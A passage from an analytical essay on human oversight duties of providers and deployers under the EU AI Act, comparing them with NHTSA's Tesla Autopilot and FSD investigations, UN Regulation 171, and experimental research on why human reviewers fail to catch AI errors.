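Article 26(5) expressly requires a deployer to suspend use of a system in one situation, when it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, without undue delay. The European Commission's *Article 79* takes the meaning of "presenting a risk" from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Under that regulation, the potential harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose or its normal or foreseeable use, so an occasional odd ranking would not qualify.

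None of this mentions supervision. One could argue that a lack of supervision is not itself a harm, since software that nobody can check may still rank people fairly. On that view, the hospital need not suspend use until it has evidence of bad rankings.

But discovering that oversight cannot work should usually be reason enough. If the provider accepted some remaining risks because it assumed that a recruiter would catch the errors, its assessment no longer holds once the hospital knows that she can't. The threshold in Article 26(5) is also low, since the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that use "may" result in a risk. The hospital could still make a respectable case for continuing if it obtained six months of discarded applications, had experienced recruiters read them without seeing the scores, and found no more mistakes than in its manual hiring.

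The duty to suspend applies to risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. A hospital that ignores the instructions already breaches Article 26(1), so this limit does not help it. A deployer that knowingly keeps using a system without workable supervision is therefore usually answerable to the regulator, either for departing from the instructions or for failing to suspend. Its breach does not excuse the provider's failure to design a system that people can oversee. Whether an injured person can claim damages from either is a separate question.

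A deployer that avoids finding out about problems is harder to deal with. The phrase "reason to consider" suggests an objective test, so a manager who has read the recruiter's complaint cannot escape the duty by ignoring the obvious conclusion. But the hospital has to monitor only on the basis of the instructions, and if these never suggest checking rejected applications, it may follow them in good faith and learn nothing. Because suspending a system in daily use is expensive, the hospital has little incentive to look further.

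Reporting can lead to corrective action that the hospital could not require on its own. Article 79 (ai-act-law.eu) requires an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the authority finds that the system does not comply, it can require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall. A provider of hiring software checks its own product before sale, so a deployer's report may prompt the first outside examination of the oversight design.

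### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also take over the provider's half of the work, sometimes without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens.

The simplest way for a deployer to become a provider is to rebrand a system. A hospital group that puts its own name on high-risk hiring software already on the market counts as the provider, although it may agree with the original provider to divide the obligations differently.

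A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose the hospital's IT department disables a lock that holds back rejection emails until somebody has opened the application. If the provider never planned for that, the hospital has probably become the provider. If the lock was an optional setting that the provider had assessed both on and off, the hospital remains a deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on a law-firm blog, notes that buyers of off-the-shelf tools with a specific function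 generally cannot make substantial modifications.

The definition covers changes that "affect" compliance and does not require the effect to be bad, so it may also cover a deployer's repairs to poor oversight design. If the hospital rewrites part of the software so that recruiters can see applications the software used to discard, the hospital may take on all the provider's obligations even though it has improved the product. A court might well read "affected" as "put in doubt", but until one does, a cautious deployer has a reason to leave the fault alone and complain to the provider.

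The remaining route is repurposing, in which a deployer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The blog's example is an organisation that builds an agent to sift CVs. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to score nurses would also be repurposing it. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes a few CVs into the chatbot would be. Teichmann reports a similar uncertainty further up the supply chain, where companies that adapt a general-purpose model do not know how much modification makes them providers.

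In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, though it keeps the role for its other customers. If the hospital then uses the system, it is both provider and deployer. It must design effective oversight, identify the measures, write the instructions, assess compliance and staff the oversight. It is also responsible if the design makes supervision infeasible.

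A deployer that turns a system into a high-risk one gets some help from the original provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the provider's duty to cooperate expressly includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer supervising the same product has no comparable claim. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital with the chatbot could then have to design oversight for a system whose weaknesses it can discover only by experiment.

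### What some deployers must write about oversight

Before they first use a high-risk system, certain deployers must put their oversight arrangements in writing, in what the European Commission's *Article 27* calls a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. AI used in critical infrastructure is exempt. A public hospital would have to assess its hiring software, but a furniture company would not. A private clinic might have to, since the European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions healthcare as an example of a task in the public interest.

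The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". It must also state how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what specific harms they risk, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints. Together, these entries can show that the deployer has too few people for the oversight it plans, as when a hospital reports eight hundred rankings a day and a single part-time recruiter to review them.

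Article 27 requires the deployer to send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority and to update the information when circumstances change. It does not require the deployer to conclude that the oversight will work, or expressly forbid use if the deployer concludes that it won't. But a hospital that had recorded that one recruiter could not keep up would find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to consider the system a risk.

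In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, though a provider's assessment can hardly describe how this hospital will staff its reviews. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers may also refer to or reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027, when the duty to carry out the assessments begins to apply.

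*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector deployers, which national authorities may exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If that is right, a national authority could require a public hospital to state how many minutes a recruiter has for each application, but probably could not require the software company to state how many she needs.

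## How Level 2 driving divides the work between manufacturer and driver

A driver who switches on Level 2 assistance does alone what the AI Act requires a hospital and its recruiter to do together. Nobody assigns her to supervise the system, trains her to do it or takes over when she is tired. She can steer, brake and switch the system off, but the manufacturer has decided nearly everything else about how she supervises it.

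The levels come from J3016, a classification of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering association, first issued in 2014. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation) and sorts features by how they divide the driving between the system and the driver. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed, and the driver does everything else, including dealing with whatever the system misses. In a chart for the public, SAE (2022) tells motorists that they are driving whenever such a feature is on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on.

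SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines a "role" as what someone is expected to do under a system's design, which may differ from what that person does. In its example, a motorist who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A feature can therefore remain Level 2 even if most of its users stop paying attention. J3016 only classifies systems, so a Level 2 label is no evidence that drivers can do what is expected of them. The AI Act requires human oversight to be effective, and a label like this would not be enough to meet that requirement.

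### What the manufacturer decides

A manufacturer decides where drivers can switch the system on, and can either block use outside the operational design domain or merely advise against it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, as intended for controlled-access highways unless it is working with a separate city-streets feature. But NHTSA's analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), includes a fatal Autopilot crash in Warrenton, Virginia, on a rural highway with crossing traffic, which controlled-access highways don't have. A Model Y hit a lorry turning across its path.

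The manufacturer also decides how the car senses attention. A simple method is to measure the torque, or turning force, that the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded after investigating fatal Autopilot crashes that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Mütze (2024) adds in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), that a weight on the wheel can fool the sensor in some cars. A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures attention better, although it cannot detect whether she is thinking about the road.

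The manufacturer also decides when the car warns the driver and what it does if the driver ignores the warnings. Until recently, European rules left manufacturers a lot of room here. The car had to show a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and sound an alarm after 30, and the system switched itself off after another 30. As Mütze points out, a car at 120 km/h covers two kilometres in that minute. After investigating crashes for two years, the Dutch Safety Board criticised these rules in 2019 for doing too little to keep drivers attentive.

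The way the controls respond to the driver is easier to overlook. When NHTSA tested Autopilot, the steering resisted drivers who tried to adjust it by hand, and Autosteer then switched off. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It could also confuse them about which functions were still on. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA studied in detail, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without realising it, while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds.

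The manufacturer also chooses the system's name, which reaches every driver, including those who never open the manual. NHTSA objected that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". NHTSA did not measure how much the name changed drivers' behaviour, so its objection is only a reasonable suspicion.

### How poor supervision became a defect

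In the United States, no authority approves a Level 2 system before it goes on sale. NHTSA acts afterwards, if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. When a driver crashes while not looking at the road, the car is not obviously defective, and a regulator could have left such crashes to the police and insurers.

NHTSA began in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA22002, which it closed in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, the remaining 467 fell into three groups:

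- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only 8. NHTSA could also reconstruct what the driver did in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 per cent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent.

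The drivers had time to act and did not use it, but these numbers alone don't justify blaming only them. NHTSA also found that the drivers were meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement when they crashed, and this pattern appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware.

NHTSA then compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". It criticized the mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. Weak checks might be enough for a system that needs help every few seconds, because a driver who stops paying attention soon finds out. They are more dangerous in a system that drives well for an hour and then fails to detect a parked fire engine. In its closing summary, NHTSA said the mismatch had created a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do, which had led to "foreseeable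 misuse and avoidable crashes". Calling the misuse "foreseeable" implies that the manufacturer should have designed for drivers' lapses.

NHTSA studied crashes, so its figures leave out drivers who saw the hazard and braked. The figures also cannot show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla generally receives automatic notice of a crash only when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in just 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA therefore based its finding on the recurring pattern of crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided, rather than on a crash rate.

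EA22002 shows that the design let drivers' attention lapse and neither detected nor corrected the lapse. It does not show that the design made supervision physically impossible, since the hazards were in view, the brakes worked, and a driver who was looking could usually have used them. Whether ordinary people could have stayed attentive if they had tried depends on the psychology of watching for long periods when little happens.

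### The recall, and doubts about the remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every car it had built with Autosteer for the US market up to that month. In its filing, Tesla said that 100 per cent of these cars had the defect, as one would expect of a design fault. According to Tesla, the defect was that in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

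Tesla did not accept NHTSA's reasoning. According to the filing, the company recalled the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The filing also repeats that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep her hands on the wheel and her attention on the road. So the regulator and the manufacturer agreed on a remedy but not on whose failure it was meant to address. Tesla saw the problem as misuse by drivers, which better controls might discourage, while NHTSA considered the controls defective because they left such misuse so easy.

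The remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks on the driver when the car was off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and signs, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine Autosteer to the highways for which Tesla says it designed the feature. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, almost 99 per cent of those recalled.

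That percentage is the share of cars that received the update, and NHTSA soon doubted whether the update worked. It opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed EA22002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, with no recorded injuries, in cars that already had the new software. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse that part. Tesla had issued updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall didn't include them.

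NHTSA's tests were more informative than the crash count, because 20 crashes among two million cars mean little without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update when the camera was obscured. This suggests that a driver who covers the camera loses much of the update's benefit, but it doesn't show how well the update works when the camera is clear.

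By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening query RQ24009, NHTSA had published no document closing it. Liability for a particular crash is a separate matter from a recall. A Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, a verdict now under appeal (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

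Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers through city streets. Despite its name, it needs a driver who watches the road at all times. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining whether FSD warns the driver in time when its cameras' view is impaired. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report.

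FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and to alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

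This comes closer to supervision that is infeasible by design than anything in EA22002. A driver can see fog for herself and ought to take over if it blinds her too. But low sun may dazzle a camera while she still sees the car in front clearly, and then she cannot tell from the road that FSD has stopped detecting it. She has to infer this from her own car not slowing down, and by then she may have very little time left. Nine crashes are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a driver needs the system to tell her when it can no longer detect the car ahead.

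NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every form of misuse it had considered during development and what it had done about each. It asked where drivers may put their hands and what else they may do while FSD is on. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

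In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk told a user who asked whether he could text while using FSD, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another is a video of a driver making espresso while the car drives itself. In a footnote on its website, however, Tesla says that FSD requires active supervision. By asking about both the statements and the footnote, NHTSA is treating publicity as part of how drivers learn what their job is. The AI Act similarly counts a provider's sales material towards the system's intended purpose.

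Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, so EA26002 remains open. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported new, partly redacted federal filings. A report that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge what part the driver's supervision played.

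### Approval before sale under UN Regulation 171

European regulators now require before sale much of what NHTSA asked for after the crashes. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The EU applies it, but the United States and Canada do not. A manufacturer must use documents, track tests and drives on public roads to show an approval authority that its system complies, and must keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

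UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the original text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse". The car must check both the driver's hands and her eyes. It must ask for her hands after five seconds off the wheel, or ten if it can confirm that she is watching the road. If she looks away, the latest permitted sequence runs like this:

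| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Warn her to look at the road |
| 8 | Intensify the warning, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell her to take control immediately |
| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

If she lets this run to the end more than once, the system must stay unavailable for the rest of the drive. The regulation also deals with several other faults that NHTSA found in Autopilot. It limits the force a driver needs to override the steering. The car must tell her when it detects that it has reached the limits of its design. If the car cannot detect some of these limits, the manufacturer must justify to the authority why this is safe. The manufacturer may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

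Mütze welcomed the eye monitoring but thought five seconds was too long, because research has linked glances of more than two seconds away from the road with at least twice the risk of a crash or near-crash. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared would have hit it before the first warning was due. Warnings after five seconds can discourage long lapses and bad habits, but they will often come too late to prevent a particular crash.

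Approval also does not establish that drivers supervise well. The introduction to the regulation acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving, and that no authority can guarantee that the driver will read and understand the manufacturer's materials. It also accepts that a system may be unable to follow every traffic rule in every country, and adds that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". An authority can test on a track whether a warning comes after five seconds, but it is largely an assumption that the driver will then make up for what the system gets wrong.

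The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD its first European approval on 10 April 2026, a type approval with provisional validity in the Netherlands. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla documented its compliance with more than 400 requirements, some under Regulation 171 and others under an exemption procedure for new technology. The driver remains legally responsible and must be able to take over at once. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands*, quotes RDW as saying that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems.

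That is a strong claim. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, says that the authority analysed data from cars driven in Europe, collected its own data and used recent Teslas without FSD in the assessment. The authority has also stressed that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable (RDW), so the crashes in EA26002 do not refute the claim. The Dutch approval opened an EU-level procedure, in which the Finnish agency Traficom (2026) was taking part in June. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, from the road-safety group ETSC, urged the Commission to pause that procedure, partly because of the American investigations.

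The rules are changing to allow the car to do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the UN's vehicle forum adopted further amendments to Regulation 171 that month. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the proposal as strengthening driver monitoring, but also covering periods when the system does not prompt the driver to hold the wheel, and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself away from highways. Norway's delegate feared that this could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments adds new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which did not really address China's request.

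### Point by point against the AI Act

The AI Act's design duties resemble those of Regulation 171 fairly closely.

| Point | Level 2 cars under UN Regulation 171 | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | The manufacturer must take effective measures against it | Oversight must address its risks |
| Overreliance | The car monitors hands and eyes and warns within fixed times | The design must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias |
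| Override and stop | The driver can override or switch off at any time, and the car stops if she does not respond | The overseer can override outputs and halt the system in a safe state |
| Limits of the system | The manufacturer declares them, and the car warns when it detects that it has reached one | The instructions describe them, and the design must let overseers understand them |
| Check before sale | An approval authority examines and tests | Most providers of stand-alone systems check themselves |
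| Person supervising | A private motorist | Staff whom the deployer selects, trains and supports |

The first four rows strengthen the analogy. In both regimes the designer has to plan for how people predictably behave, and NHTSA reached the same position without a rule like Regulation 171. Its reasoning also applies fairly easily to office work. If recruiters in many hospitals approve a ranking without reading it, and the software records each approval as a completed review, the provider cannot defend itself merely by saying that the recruiters were supposed to read it.

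The comparison between Level 2 driving and AI oversight is weaker on checks before sale. In Europe, a carmaker must show an authority that its warnings arrive on time. A hiring-software company usually assesses its own product, and no rule yet sets how long a recruiter can approve rankings at four seconds each before the software must warn them. European car approval therefore shows what a stricter AI Act might look like, but it is a poor guide to how the present Act will work. NHTSA's practice of acting after harm occurs is probably a better guide for most stand-alone systems.

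Level 2 driving involves no employer, so only the design and ordinary human limits can explain a widespread failure. This helps the comparison in one respect, because a provider of hiring software also has to plan for both. But before applying a finding about cars to a hospital, one would have to rule out that the hospital gave its recruiter too little time.

Training is a clearer difference between Level 2 driving and human oversight of AI. Most drivers are consumers who learn about the system from a screen, a salesman or the internet, and the manufacturer cannot choose them. A provider of hiring software can expect the deployer to have chosen and trained the people who oversee it. Some designs that would be indefensible in a family car may therefore be acceptable for a radiologist, or for a recruiter who has spent a week practising on cases with planted errors.

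Level 2 drivers also usually have less time to intervene than people who oversee AI decisions. In half the crashes that NHTSA timed, the driver had between no useful warning and about five seconds. A recruiter can put an application aside and ask a colleague, and the hospital that employs her can add reviewers or slow the queue. If she still has no time to read applications, the hospital is more likely to be at fault. The difference shrinks for AI that acts at machine speed, such as software that disconnects part of an electricity grid. Overseeing such a system may even be harder than supervising a car, because the driver at least has seconds to react.

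But the driver can see the road through the windscreen, which gives her a source of information independent of the system she is supervising. The hazards in EA22002 were visible to anyone who looked. A recruiter who receives only a score has no such source, and will see nothing wrong with a list that omits the best nurse. The visibility crashes are the nearest parallel, because there the driver needed information that only the car could provide. The analogy therefore understates how much depends on the provider, since an attentive driver can partly make up for a poor display, while an attentive recruiter may have nothing to check the score against.

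Drivers and deployers each have some advantage in deciding whether to refuse a system. A driver can switch the system off in a second and lose only some convenience, whereas a hospital that suspends its hiring software has a backlog by the end of the week. But the hospital can test a product on its own staff before buying it, and it gathers evidence through its duties to keep logs and monitor use. A driver sees only her own journeys and has no comparable duties. A deployer that keeps using a system despite evidence of problems is therefore harder to excuse than a driver who trusted her car. This is one reason not to assume that an AI provider bears the same share of the blame as a car manufacturer.

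Mistakes are also much easier to investigate in driving than in hiring. A crash leaves a wreck, a video and recorder data, from which NHTSA could tell to within a few seconds how long a lorry had been in view. When hiring software wrongly ranks a nurse last, the nurse just doesn't get a call. An authority that wanted to repeat NHTSA's analysis for hiring software would first have to work out which rejections were mistakes, possibly after the deployers had deleted their logs.

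## Why supervision fails, and which party controls each cause

Unlike a car crash, a wrong rejection leaves no wreckage to inspect, but an investigator can still examine the conditions in which the recruiter worked. She may have had too little time or information, too many applications, or no permission to change the ranking. Her attention may have faded, or she may have trusted the score too readily. These causes often occur together but need different remedies, some available only to the provider and others only to the deployer.

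### Too little time

To check a recommendation properly, a person has to form her own judgement and compare it with the system's. If she is in a hurry, she can instead start from the recommendation and adjust it a little.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how a deadline affects this. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

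The researchers measured how far each expert moved from the original estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7 per cent) in each condition. But the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4.

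The difference in error size rests on only 19 cases in each condition, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance. They also point out that in practice, pathologists' time pressure usually comes from heavy caseloads rather than a countdown clock. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, so the study is not a reason to avoid it, but it does suggest that people who are short of time depend more on the system being right.

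The deployer sets the pace of work and can slow it down. The provider has some influence too, because the product's design determines how long a proper check takes. If a recruiter must open three screens to compare an application with its score, she will check fewer applications an hour. The provider also controls any timer in the product, such as one that sends a rejection unless somebody objects in time.

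### Too little information

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for cues that something has gone wrong. People monitor less well when those cues are hidden, arrive late or are spread across several systems. For example, a recruiter may see a score in one program and a nursing registration in another and never connect them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice defects in AI-written code without an obvious cue. Each of the 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they missed 43 of the 71 defects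 that the checks didn't catch. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Participants could have found the silent defects by reading the code and requirements and running their own tests, and they had been told in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. The study therefore shows how much people rely on a visible sign of trouble, even when the other evidence is available to them. They would presumably find fewer defects if the software hid that evidence too.

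The provider controls most of these cues, since it decides what the screen shows and what sets off an alert. The deployer can help by choosing reviewers who know the subject. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This gives a hospital a modest reason to prefer a reviewer who knows nursing to one who knows the software.

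### Attention that fades when errors are rare

People watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as the signal becomes rarer and the watch becomes longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this decline well documented in research on human performance. A reliable system makes this worse because each correct output gives the person another reason to stop checking. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

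Level 2 driving has the same structure. NHTSA found that many Autopilot drivers hit hazards that had been visible for seconds, as one would expect if their attention had faded. But NHTSA studied crashes and did not measure how attention changed over a journey.

In the programming experiment, participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This may mean that a visible failure keeps people alert for only a very short time. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and an earlier visible failure made no difference to detection across the whole experiment.

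In a car, the manufacturer controls almost everything that could keep the driver attentive. In an office, the deployer can shorten shifts, rotate staff and mix reviewing with other work. The provider can change the task, for example by having the recruiter judge some applications before she sees their ranks, so that she does more than wait for a mistake.

Feedback may also help. Participants caught 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could explain some of that improvement. A hospital would struggle to give similar feedback, because it seldom learns which of the nurses it rejected would have been good.

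Counting clicks is also a poor way to measure attention. Participants who caught a silent defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. An employer that treats pauses as idleness could penalise the people who are reading.

### Over-reliance on the output

A person can pay full attention and still give the system's answer too much weight. A number on the screen becomes a starting point that is hard to ignore. In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own earlier judgements did.

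The largest test with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from a system its developers had programmed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to an account of the study by EU Policy Lab (2025). The professionals therefore did not filter out discrimination, and the provider's choice of system mattered more than their presence.

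*BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

Some recruiters do correct the system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender fairness of recruiting shortlists, with higher scores for fairer lists. The AI's recommendations scored 0.699 at best, while the shortlists recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand produced shortlists that scored 0.813. Choosing from a list may leave more room for independent judgement than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. If so, the design of the choice could partly explain why oversight helped here and failed in the Commission's experiment.

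Both parties can reduce over-reliance. The provider decides whether the recruiter sees the score before or after the application, and how certain the score looks. The deployer decides how to train her and whether disagreeing with the software puts her at any disadvantage.

### Too many cases

An excessive caseload goes on for months, unlike a short deadline. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. The number of reviewers grows slowly, while the people submitting material can easily produce more of it with AI. Job applications are a good example. The paper proposes limiting how much material enters review.

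*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar condition "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. These problems may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong. The caseload claims in both papers rest on reasoning rather than workplace measurements, but they fit the experiments on time pressure.

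The deployer controls the number of reviewers and can limit the intake. But the provider influences how much of the system's work needs review, and the system's advertised accuracy does not always reveal this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test called READY, which measures how much human review AI systems need to reach a chosen level of reliability. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but one needed about a third more review than the other to reach 76 per cent reliability (39.2 per cent against 29.6 per cent).

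### No authority to intervene

A supervisor's lack of authority comes more from rules than from psychology, so an investigator can often establish it by reading the employer's procedures and asking what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

How much a lack of authority matters depends partly on the design. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* compares a required approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. With a gate, the software cannot reject anyone until the recruiter acts, so even a junior recruiter can delay a decision that worries her. With a switch, the software goes ahead unless she steps in, so hesitating out of fear of her manager has the same result as agreeing. The deployer grants the recruiter's authority, but the provider usually chooses between gate and switch.

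Most experiments on oversight leave out workplace pressure to agree with the system. The pathologists, for example, could reject the AI's figure without annoying a manager or missing a target. People who do face those consequences probably defer to the system more than these studies suggest.

### Who must deal with automation bias

The deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. Yet the Act mentions the bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface, the information on it and the instructions. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, among people the provider may never meet, and it also depends on their workload, training and tiredness, on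 the difficulty of the task, and on whether they have to account for their decisions.

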